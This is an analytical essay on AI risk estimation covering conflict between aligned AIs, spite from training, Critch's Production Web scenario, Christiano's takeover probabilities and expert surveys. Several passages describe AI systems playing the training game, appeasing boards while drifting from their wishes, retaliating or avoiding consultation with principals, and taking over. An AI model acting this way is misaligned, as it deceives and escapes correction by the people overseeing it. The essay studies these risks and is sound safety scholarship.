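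*A missing capability.* A company is racing a foreign rival to supply its government with an AI for cyber-defence. To save time, it chooses a design that can't prove anything about its intentions to an outsider. Hundreds of other systems soon depend on the AI, and replacing it becomes impractical. Then a software fault on its side knocks out part of the rival's power grid. The AI knows that this was an accident but can't prove it, and the rival's AI retaliates, even though both AIs know exactly what their principals want.

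An AI might learn what a trade minister wants by studying her past negotiations. Human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. If the minister made this error, the AI could mistake it for a preference. In a crisis over a shipping route, it might then turn down a deal that benefits both countries because it believes she would rather lose the route than let the other side profit. Clifton and colleagues would call this a mistake about an object-level preference, meaning how good or bad a particular outcome is. An AI can also be wrong about its principal's "meta-preferences", such as how she would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem.

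In one example, a missile strike destroys a government's command centre, and the government's AI has to decide whether to retaliate. It has wrongly concluded that its leaders would want massive retaliation, and nobody is left to correct it. DiGiovanni gives a related example in which developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone, this seemingly sensible rule would block even a change that would make later conflicts less destructive, because no one could approve it.

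Consultation can also fail when it does happen. An AI that briefs a general every morning might unintentionally make her more suspicious of a rival over time. When the AI asks her about a first strike, she agrees, though she would have rejected the idea on the day she deployed it.

Unendorsed conflict requires two failures together, so it could be rare even if each failure is fairly common. In another example with invented percentages, an aligned AI has a 10% chance of a dangerous gap in ability or understanding, and consultation fails to catch 10% of those gaps, so the risk is 1%.

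### Leaving the problem to aligned assistants

An obvious objection is that nobody needs to solve these problems yet. If alignment succeeds, people will have AI assistants that can do research far faster than humans, and they can ask those assistants how to avoid wars.

Clifton and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend setting aside questions that assistants could answer later and working on how to use those assistants well. For example, they have in mind a manual for overseers on how to train AIs to avoid failures of cooperation. They want to start now mostly because aligned AIs might lock in bad commitments before anyone has done the research, and some AIs might become incorrigibly misaligned before they can contribute much to it.

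Torges's more basic reply is that any standard for choosing a deal will favour one side, so AIs trying to agree on one face a new bargaining problem, which can fail in the same way as the original. They might reason their way to a compromise, but he sees no guarantee that training will favour AIs that do. He thinks today's developers are better placed to agree, because they can't yet tell which arrangement would benefit them and can easily see that war would be bad for everyone. They could make their systems compatible or build a single joint system. Even so, in his simple model of two developers, agreement is far from certain in a close race, where each may have to choose before seeing what the other has done.

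The strength of the objection depends on whether good advice comes before the irreversible decisions. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports that the models he and his colleagues had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about new approaches to bargaining, even when given a lot of background material. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and later models may do much better.

### Spite in systems that are not aligned

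Clifton and colleagues also argue that intent alignment isn't necessary for reducing conflict, because people might be able to make even a misaligned AI less inclined to fight.

Nobody knows what a misaligned AI will want, but Clifton and colleagues argue that overseers may be able to prevent spite without knowing the AI's other goals. Their example extends SmartVault, an imaginary AI security system from an earlier report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Two SmartVaults train in a shared environment, and the overseers repeatedly keep whichever earns the higher reward. Each system might come to value telling the truth, only appearing truthful, or something else. Whatever it values, lowering its rival's reward by one point helps it win just as much as raising its own by one point. Either SmartVault could therefore come to value harming the other as an end in itself. The overseers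 can remove this pressure toward spite if they stop choosing between the systems in this way, even if they still can't make either one truthful.

In the bargaining example, an AI that kept this one-for-one trade-off after training would have an *s* of 1. Two such AIs could find no deal that both preferred to war. But training might leave much weaker spite, or none.

The argument also depends on the AI forming its motives before it starts "playing the training game", that is, behaving well in training only because good scores serve some other goal. After that, changes to the rewards may change its behaviour but not what it wants. The spite must also spread from one training partner to rivals in general. Clifton and colleagues think this is more likely if the AI trains against many different opponents, since a general habit of harming whoever it faces is simpler than a separate grudge against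 each. They compare this with human evolution. An observer might not have guessed exactly what people would come to care about, but could have predicted from how they competed that they would sometimes want to harm or help one another.

Macé and colleagues describe other ways spite could develop. Spite can make an AI's threats more believable, and training may reward that. An AI may also copy vengeful behaviour from human examples, or turn a useful habit of punishing cheats into a wish to hurt them. To reduce these pressures, developers could score AIs on their own results instead of against one another, replace some zero-sum games in training, and filter the human examples. A less spiteful AI might get worse deals from ruthless competitors, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. They think reducing spite is only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm, and they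 aren't confident that anyone can reduce it in a misaligned AI.

### Later work and the missing probability

The Center's two main research programmes now roughly match the two directions Clifton and colleagues recommended in 2022. DiGiovanni leads the bargaining work on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result. In the bargaining example, each would then expect 50 points from failed talks instead of 30, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. They wouldn't need to agree on what is fair. But an AI that no longer fears a real war might demand more, so its rival might refuse the agreement.

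DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such arrangements by default, but he thinks this is not overwhelmingly likely, because people or early AIs could carelessly rule them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a first round of tests of whether current models will make commitments that rule out such arrangements.

The other programme studies how language models acquire malicious traits such as spitefulness. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), researchers there had investigated whether training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, makes AI spiteful more generally, but had not yet published the results. This research would test the SmartVault argument fairly directly.

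None of this work estimates the probability of conflict if alignment succeeds, which the two-term sum needs. Clifton and colleagues set out only to map what is logically possible, and DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda and the Center's two updates give no such probability. A post from outside the group, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, claims that the risk of catastrophe is far higher with intent-aligned AGI than with AI aligned with the values of society. This comparison doesn't give forecasters a probability they could use in the sum.

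### Where partly aligned AI falls

Clifton and colleagues consider a world where intent alignment succeeds and then one where it fails. Both include partly aligned AI, though the paper uses other names for it.

The AI that misread the trade minister is intent-aligned by Christiano's definition, because it was trying to do what she wanted. It is only partly aligned, however, because it serves her well from day to day but departs from her wishes in a crisis. Forecasters estimating conflict "if alignment succeeds" will include this AI if they are thinking of the fault tree, but will omit its whole branch if they picture an AI that understands its principal perfectly.

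Clifton and colleagues call it a clear case of misalignment if an AI acquires a preference for conflict, such as spite, that nobody wanted it to have. However, the misaligned AI they go on to discuss is one that will start playing the training game later in its training, and Macé and colleagues picture a similar AI that eventually takes over. An AI that does nearly everything its principal asks but is spiteful toward one rival is very different. It may never attempt a takeover, so an estimate like Carlsmith's could miss it. The fault tree also misses it, because it has no branch for an AI that wants to fight. Classifying such cases by their cause is no easier when the AIs belong to companies, as the dispute over the Production Web scenario shows.

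Macé and colleagues come closer to treating alignment as a matter of degree. They write that conflict can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one of the AIs is "sufficiently intent-aligned". If none is, the AIs will ignore human preferences whoever wins, so people have less to lose from the conflict. Yet Macé and colleagues also expect work on reducing spite to matter most where alignment fails, since successful alignment would remove unwanted spite anyway. Both conditions can hold at once if an AI is aligned enough to preserve much of what people value but still has some spite, or if an aligned AI faces a spiteful, misaligned one.

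To cover partly aligned AI, the fault tree would need to include spite as another cause of conflict. Consultation would also be less reliable, because an AI with a grudge has a reason to avoid asking its principal, or to describe the crisis in a way that favours war. If the chance of a dangerous flaw rose from 10% to 20%, and the chance that consultation missed it rose from 10% to 30%, the risk, which is the product of the two, would rise from 1% to 6%. These figures are again invented. An AI that departed from its principal's wishes by refusing to fight would lower the risk instead.

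## The Production Web, a scenario classed both as misalignment and as bargaining failure

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a blog post of 31 March 2021, the AI risk researcher Andrew Critch told a story of human extinction that he calls the Production Web. Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, argued with him at length in the comments, and they couldn't agree on whether the AI systems in the story were misaligned. How the story is classified matters for the two-term sum, because estimates of misalignment risk and conflict risk could both include it, or both leave it out.

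### From management software to extinction

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flows, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that don't adopt it start to fall behind.

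The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities form a web with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and together they need nothing from outside. One company develops an engineering version of the management software, which can also improve the original. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers left, though the departing staff get very generous payouts.

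Each company now more or less maximises production in its own industry. Its real objectives are a large, opaque set of parameters left by training that rewarded productive business practices. People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members worry, but they can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and prices are very low.

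By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them, so the companies no longer need to please anybody. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

### The same ending with a different cast

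Critch then retells the story with the roles changed, and humanity dies out in every version. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries adopt looser rules and their economies boom, so the stricter countries either follow or lose influence.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever participants carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea and comments as tkgilbert, explains it in terms of markets. He would try to understand such a failure by looking for monopolies, unions or captured regulators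 before looking at what any particular firm did.

In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, because competitors would take over its role. Critch still wants AI systems to have strong preferences against human extinction, but he also wants less competitive pressure. He calls the two kinds of remedy "complementary, and arguably necessary".

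A later reviewer of the post admired it but objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. All the versions of the story share this assumption, so their shared ending is not evidence that a real economy would end up the same way.

### The exchange with Christiano

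Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected first. She thought the failures looked like ordinary misalignment because the AI systems don't serve their own users or owners. Critch asked her to point to a single decision that showed this. Christiano answered that he had read the story as Kosoy had, although it describes so few decisions that it is hard to say which are misaligned.

Christiano asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its AI were aligned with the shareholders. He argued that a company with an aligned AI would also automate, trade and produce as much as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI should work as hard to secure them as other AIs worked to build factories. An aligned AI running a company would also explain to the board what was going wrong.

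Critch replied that the AI chief executive at first reports to the board at regular meetings, and the board's corrections keep it closely aligned. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them more and more often. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. He considers this a bargaining failure and said he should have used that term more often in the story.

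Christiano considers an AI like this plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, and he sees preventing such behaviour as a central purpose of alignment research. He thinks the AI systems in the story know they could serve their principals much better but don't care.

Another commenter suspected that the disagreement depended on how much work the meetings involve, which Critch doesn't specify in his story. If a small team could bring the AI back into line in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with, but if doing so took a large share of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

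### Alignment as a scalar

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a Boolean, a property that a system either has or lacks. Critch used the word for a scalar, a quantity that can be higher or lower, and doubted that any Boolean notion of alignment was useful. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1.

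If an AI makes a million decisions and each has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, it will almost certainly make some unacceptable ones, about a hundred on average. Whether these lead to disaster depends on whether people can correct them. In Critch's story people can't, because the company boards have given up the meetings where they would have corrected them.

Christiano was happy to talk about alignment as a scalar, though he thought they both considered it messier than a single number. He still held that the story was dangerous "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned". By this point, both men accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but they disagreed about how misaligned the AIs in the story were and whether competition would make them that way.

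Christiano thinks a company that looks after people loses little to competitors by doing so. In his example, the average investor saves 99% of income, while one investor saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his argument.

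Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when organisations that care only about power might grow fastest and others would invest in them or copy them. He added that groups with simple, shared goals may cooperate more easily. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American manufacturer that shared its know-how freely with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so he saw no reason for the production-maximisers to cooperate unusually well. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post. They did not reach agreement on this point in the exchange.

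In his AXRP interview that December, Christiano said that AI could go badly in ways other than misalignment, but in saying so he did not withdraw his objection to the Production Web.

### The case that one-to-one alignment is enough

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, went further than Christiano and argued that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its own principal would remove "a supermajority of the risk". An AI would meet his standard if it tried to help its principal and didn't lie to or murder them, even if it wasn't perfectly aligned.

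Shulman argued that honest AI advisers would warn American and Chinese leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. These governments already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for much less serious reasons. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Only a handful of governments would need to agree, and they could slow down without losing their lead over smaller countries. He conceded that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries catch up with the great powers before anyone could stop them.

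Another commenter offered a counterexample based on the "Flash War", a companion story in Critch's post. In that story, two countries rely on automatic retaliation, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the commenter's version, the military AIs are mostly aligned but worse at bargaining than their governments believe. They recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and the governments agree. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such poor forecasters. The commenter answered that leaders might see the AIs do well in other fields and wrongly assume that they were good at this too. Honesty alone would not prevent such a war, since the AIs would believe their own bad advice. Their poor bargaining is the kind of missing capability that appears in Clifton and colleagues' fault tree.

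*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* is a later statement of the claim on Critch's side. It argues that even if researchers solve alignment "in every useful sense", competition will push people to give AIs more and more authority. It calls the result gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human control.

### What would have prevented the outcome

Asking what would have saved humanity is more informative than asking which label fits. Rohin Shah, summarising the story for the Alignment Newsletter, said that it requires both poor coordination and poor intent alignment, and that it would no longer be very plausible if either problem were much less severe. Critch agreed.

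A commenter on the post proposed a simpler case, in which two AIs each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. They compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable, even though each is "pretty much aligned". An extended version with invented numbers shows when each remedy works.

Suppose that 100 companies each have an AI that decides whether to expand. Each expansion lowers human welfare by 1 point, and people die out if all 100 companies expand. By expanding, a company also improves its own position by 10 points compared with staying as it is, whatever the others do. These gains come at the other companies' expense, so they cancel out if everyone expands. If an AI gives human welfare a weight of *w* and its company's position a weight of 1 − *w*, it will expand when

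10 × (1 − *w*) > *w*

With *w* at 0.9, expanding is worth 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 points to each AI, so they all expand. Human welfare falls by 100 points, and no company gains on the others. Each AI ends up 90 points worse off by its own standards than if none had expanded.

Better alignment would prevent this. The threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so raising *w* from 0.90 to 0.92 would make every AI hold back. A binding agreement not to expand, which all the AIs would prefer, would have the same effect. If the weight on the company's position is a flaw from training, either remedy saves humanity, and both "misalignment" and "bargaining failure" are accurate names for what happened.

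Now suppose that the shareholders themselves give their company's position a weight of 0.1 and nothing else changes. The companies behave as before, but the AIs are now doing what their principals want, so aligning them more closely with the shareholders would achieve nothing. People would need an agreement, or a government that imposed limits on everyone.

The reverse can happen if the AIs care only about control, since they may be excellent at making agreements and still leave nothing for people. In Critch's fastest version of the Production Web, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid conflict. They keep out of one another's way, but humanity still dies out. Better bargaining between those AIs would not have helped anyone, though an earlier agreement between their human owners might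 have kept such systems from spreading.

The main version of the Production Web looks most like the case where either remedy would work, at least with the details Critch added in the comments. The boards don't want to die, so AIs that shared their priorities closely enough would have protected the oxygen supply or pressed for a deal to protect it. An agreement between the boards to keep holding their meetings would also have given people a chance to correct the AIs before losing control. But if people couldn't have corrected the AIs through those meetings, as Christiano's reading suggests, the agreement would only have delayed the outcome.

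### Counting the Production Web once

Someone who accepts Critch's reading might leave the Production Web out of an estimate of misalignment risk because the boards told their AIs to compete, while someone who accepts Christiano's might leave it out of an estimate of conflict risk because the AIs were misaligned. Adding these two estimates would omit the scenario entirely. If Critch and Christiano each counted it under the risk he emphasises, the total would include it twice.

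The conflict estimate could also miss this scenario because the companies trade peacefully for most of the story, and a forecaster who pictures wars and threats may not think of them. The boards approve each step towards automation, so the outcome could look endorsed even though every board would have preferred a general slowdown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe like the Production Web, a 6% chance of any other misalignment catastrophe and a 2% chance of any other conflict catastrophe. If no two of these happen together, the total risk is 12%. Adding an estimate of misalignment risk to an estimate of conflict risk would give 8% if neither included catastrophes like the Production Web, and 16% if both did.

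Assigning the 4% to either misalignment or conflict by convention gives the right total but a misleading comparison. Misalignment risk is five times conflict risk if the Production Web counts as misalignment (10% against 2%), and the two are equal if it counts as conflict (6% each). A third category for catastrophes that either remedy would have prevented avoids this problem. Alignment work and work on agreements can then both count as reducing the 4%, but their effects can't be added together. If each would independently prevent a quarter of these catastrophes, together they would prevent about 44%, not 50%, because both would prevent some of the same ones.

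In the comments, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance of a world takeover by a single power. A reader who took the 3% as his estimate of misalignment risk, and added someone else's estimate of war between aligned AIs, would leave out most of the risk he had in mind. Adding his 10% to Carlsmith's estimate could count some futures twice. Shulman pointed out that a disaster involving AIs from several companies or countries might be a revolt by badly aligned systems that were given so much freedom mainly because of competition.

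## How much probability forecasters put between takeover and full success

Two years after his argument with Critch over the Production Web, Christiano published rough probabilities for how advanced AI might turn out. People often asked him for the chance of "a really bad outcome", which could mean several things, so he treated takeover, mass death and lasting damage to humanity's future as separate events. His estimates therefore allow for futures in which AI neither takes over nor turns out well.

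### Christiano's 2023 probabilities

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This includes a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over. The other 7% is the chance that those systems don't take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later.

He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 of those 20 percentage points to AI takeover and the other 9 to different causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

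Christiano's broadest figure is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. It is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for everything else, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. He labelled the 9% "extinction" here, although he had defined it as most humans dying. He told a commenter that he had assumed extinction and most humans dying were about equally likely.

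Partly aligned AI could belong to any of these groups or to the remaining 54%. The examples in the last column are illustrations that don't come from Christiano.

| Outcome | Probability | A possible role for partly aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | An AI seizes control but still honours some of what people want |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | A mostly obedient military AI starts a war |
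| Irreversible damage of another kind | 15% | AI advisers please their users and slowly ruin their judgement |
| None of these | 54% | AI has flaws that people correct or put up with |

The 7% for later takeovers probably also includes cases of partly aligned AI, because an AI might be loyal enough never to rebel and still be careless about what its successor wants. But a fully intent-aligned AI could also build a bad successor by mistake, so the 7% doesn't isolate partly aligned AI either.

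The 54% isn't a probability of success either, because it includes bad futures that aren't irreversible. A commenter objected to treating "good" and "irreversibly damaged" as the only two kinds of future, and gave the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power. If he ruled for a thousand years and a free society then replaced him, the damage would be terrible but not irreversible. The 54% would include both that world and one with fully aligned AI and sensible governments, and Christiano's figures don't show how likely each is.

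The list is more useful for estimating conflict. Dividing the 9% by the 78% of futures without a takeover gives about an 11.5% chance that most people die some other way if AI doesn't take over. This average includes futures with partly aligned AI, as the two-term sum requires. However, it covers terrorism and wars that people deliberately start, as well as wars that AI systems cause. Adding a separate conflict estimate to Christiano's 46% would count some wars twice. Some of the "unwise commitments" in the 15% might be bargaining failures too.

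### Survival after a takeover

Christiano gives a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance that a takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI. These figures seem to imply that most people survive half of all takeovers, but a commenter pointed out that the 22% has no time limit. If there were a further 3% chance that a takeover kills most people after those ten years, the chance of mass death given a takeover would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. Christiano replied to a similar question that almost all his takeover probability falls within the ten years, though he hadn't drawn the distinction when he wrote his list of estimates. That doesn't fully answer the commenter, because a takeover in year nine could kill most people in year twelve.

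Another commenter asked why so many people would survive, and suggested that humans might still be useful for a while or that the AI might be partially aligned, a possibility the commenter thought researchers rarely discussed. Christiano thought survival depended mainly on AI systems caring a small amount about humans. They might do so because of ordinary morality, because their values are complicated and messy, or because of more exotic arguments for cooperating with distant agents. He found all of these reasons plausible. He hadn't thought deeply about the question, because he expected a world where AI cares little about people to be bad for them whether or not they survive.

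An AI that cared about humans just enough to spare them, but ignored almost everything else its principals wanted, would hardly count as partly aligned. The share of takeovers that leave survivors therefore can't be used as the share that involve partly aligned AI. Another commenter was more hopeful about the survivors' lives and thought that many humans would live fairly well after about half of the takeovers he pictured. He therefore put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20% rather than 30%. Many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, but he took this mostly as a sign that explicit probabilities carry little information on this subject.

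Christiano asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his 46% estimate varied over that range, the remaining 54% would vary between 34% and 67%. Only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

The figures also assume that people try to prevent disaster. In the comments, Christiano put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50% if nobody tries to avoid it, against 15% with the efforts he expected. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published by 80,000 Hours with an introduction as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of takeover close to 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His estimate for reckless development has therefore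 barely changed, but he has become much more worried about timing, and thinks an attempt to overthrow a government could succeed as early as the following year. He also expects the risk to stay exceptionally high with realistic policies, which seems to imply a risk above 15% or 22%.

In a September 2026 statement, which Raj quotes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it "without more robust alignment". If he is right, outcomes with AI aligned only as well as today's systems would count as takeover once that AI became far more capable. That would leave less of the remaining probability for partly aligned AI, as would Mowshowitz's doubts about fragile alignment.

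### Which AI the survivors live with

*Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* is a post about whether a civilisation that avoids extinction should expect a good future or a dystopia. Its commenters disagreed about whether humanity, if it survives the arrival of powerful AI, is more likely to live with aligned AI or with misaligned AI that for some reason didn't kill everyone.

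One commenter thought the most likely future without extinction was one in which a single dominant AI narrowly misses alignment and causes a great deal of suffering. A sceptic replied that failed alignment usually leaves no people at all. An AI might learn to keep its reward signal on instead of serving the person who controls it, or training might produce an unintended goal-seeking process inside the system, with goals unrelated to anything human. In either case, the sceptic argued, the AI's preferred outcome would be unlikely to include people, because a "person" is complicated to specify.

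The sceptic then appealed to Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability after learning something new. Here the new information is that people survived. If aligned AI always lets people survive and misaligned AI rarely does, most survivors should be living with aligned AI, provided alignment wasn't very unlikely to begin with. Writing *a* for the chance of alignment and *s* for the chance that people survive misaligned AI:

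P(misaligned, given survival) = (1 − *a*) × *s* / [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*]

The commenters gave no numbers, so the ones below are invented. If alignment is 30% likely and people survive in 5% of misaligned worlds, then people survive with misaligned AI in 3.5% of all worlds and with aligned AI in 30%. About 10% of the worlds with survivors (3.5 ÷ 33.5) therefore have misaligned AI.

The commenter who expected near misses rejected the proviso, believing that full alignment was extremely unlikely. In this view, it is a tiny target surrounded by a wide range of outcomes in which an AI is aligned enough to keep people alive but fails to preserve some important part of what they value. If alignment is 2% likely and people survive in 30% of misaligned worlds, they survive with an aligned AI in 2% of all worlds and with a misaligned AI in 29.4%. The AI is then misaligned in about 94% of the worlds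 where people survive.

The two cases differ in both inputs. Changing one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Misaligned share of surviving worlds (invented inputs) | 5% of misaligned worlds survive | 30% of misaligned worlds survive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of alignment | 10% | 41% |
| 2% chance of alignment | 71% | 94% |

If the chance of alignment is as low as 2%, AI is misaligned in most of the worlds where humanity survives, even if misaligned AI nearly always kills everyone. The sceptic's assumption that aligned AI never causes extinction has less effect on the result. Writers on AI conflict would dispute it, but if a tenth of the aligned worlds also ended in extinction, the 10% would rise only to about 11%.

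The share of surviving worlds that have misaligned AI can depend heavily, though, on whether partly aligned AI counts as aligned. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI is fully aligned in 2% of worlds, partly aligned in 28% and severely misaligned in 70%, and that people survive in all of the first two groups and in 5% of the third. If one counts partly aligned AI as aligned, they put the chance of alignment at 30% and conclude that about 10% of surviving worlds have misaligned AI. If the other counts only full alignment, they put the chance at 2% and conclude that the share is 94%.

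The commenters disagreed about more than wording, because the sceptic expected most failed attempts at alignment to be lethal and the other commenter didn't. But whether "misaligned" AI is likely in scenarios where people survive depends on how one classifies the 28%. How good or bad life would be with a nearly aligned AI is a separate question.

Another participant in the discussion thought that ruthless competition would remove humans fairly quickly unless AI systems had constraints that protected humans. Those constraints would be a kind of alignment, though perhaps incomplete or broken. On that view, human survival is evidence that AI is at least slightly aligned, which fits Christiano's belief that survival depends on AI caring a little.

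Christiano's list gives a rough estimate of how often most people survive but humanity's future is irreversibly damaged. He puts the chance that most people are alive after ten years at 80%. Subtracting the takeovers that kill most people from all takeovers leaves 11%, so AI has taken over or will take over in about 14% of the worlds where most people survive. Another 15% of all worlds suffer some other irreversible damage without mass death. Together these make up 26 of the 80 percentage points, or about a third. Christiano therefore expects the future to still be open in most surviving worlds, but his figures don't show how many of them have partly aligned AI.

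### Surveys with a scale of outcomes

Philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts about the long-run effects of machine intelligence at roughly human level. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they report that the experts gave about a one-in-three chance that it would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure includes both human extinction and futures that are merely worse than they would be without such AI, so it can't serve as an estimate of misalignment catastrophe.

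*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers divided their probability among five long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

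These medians add up to only 75%. Medians taken separately need not add up to 100%, since the median answer for each outcome can come from a different person. A forecaster therefore can't add the medians for the three middle outcomes and say that researchers put 53% probability between the extremes.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a series of larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Many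 researchers on both sides therefore spread their probability widely, but they didn't necessarily put much of it on middling outcomes, because someone who expects either paradise or extinction also spreads it widely.

AI Impacts also asked directly for the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers who answered this version in 2023. Other respondents got different wordings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four questions about outcomes like extinction had a median of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%.

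The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The mean across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, is 18.2%. Of the researchers, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

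These percentages don't belong in either term of the two-term sum. The question covers anything that AI advances might cause, so a respondent could include a takeover, a war between loyal AI systems, or terrorists using AI to make a virus. It treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as one event, so the answers don't separate Christiano's 11% for takeovers with many survivors from his 11% for takeovers with few. The remaining 90% covers everything from a wonderful future to a long dictatorship.

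The sample is another reason for caution. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round, got 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and AI had improved a great deal in that time.

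The choice of respondents can strongly affect an estimate, as the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows. Before the discussion began, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The gap could reflect the audience's choice to attend an event on this subject, the more than two years between the surveys, or the question's new reference to "unimpeded" AI development. AI researchers who choose to fill in a survey about the future of AI may also differ from those who don't, though probably by less.

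### The survey of risk scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability of each of five scenarios for how this happened, with a sixth option for anything else.

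In the "Superintelligence" scenario, one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by Christiano. In Part 2, several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. In Part 1, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose *some* of their influence. The remaining scenarios are a war between humans that AI has made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

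| Scenario, assuming an AI-caused existential catastrophe | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. The medians for the individual scenarios sum to less than that, again because separate medians don't generally add up to the median of the total. The other half of the probability lay outside the disasters that most writing on AI risk had described.

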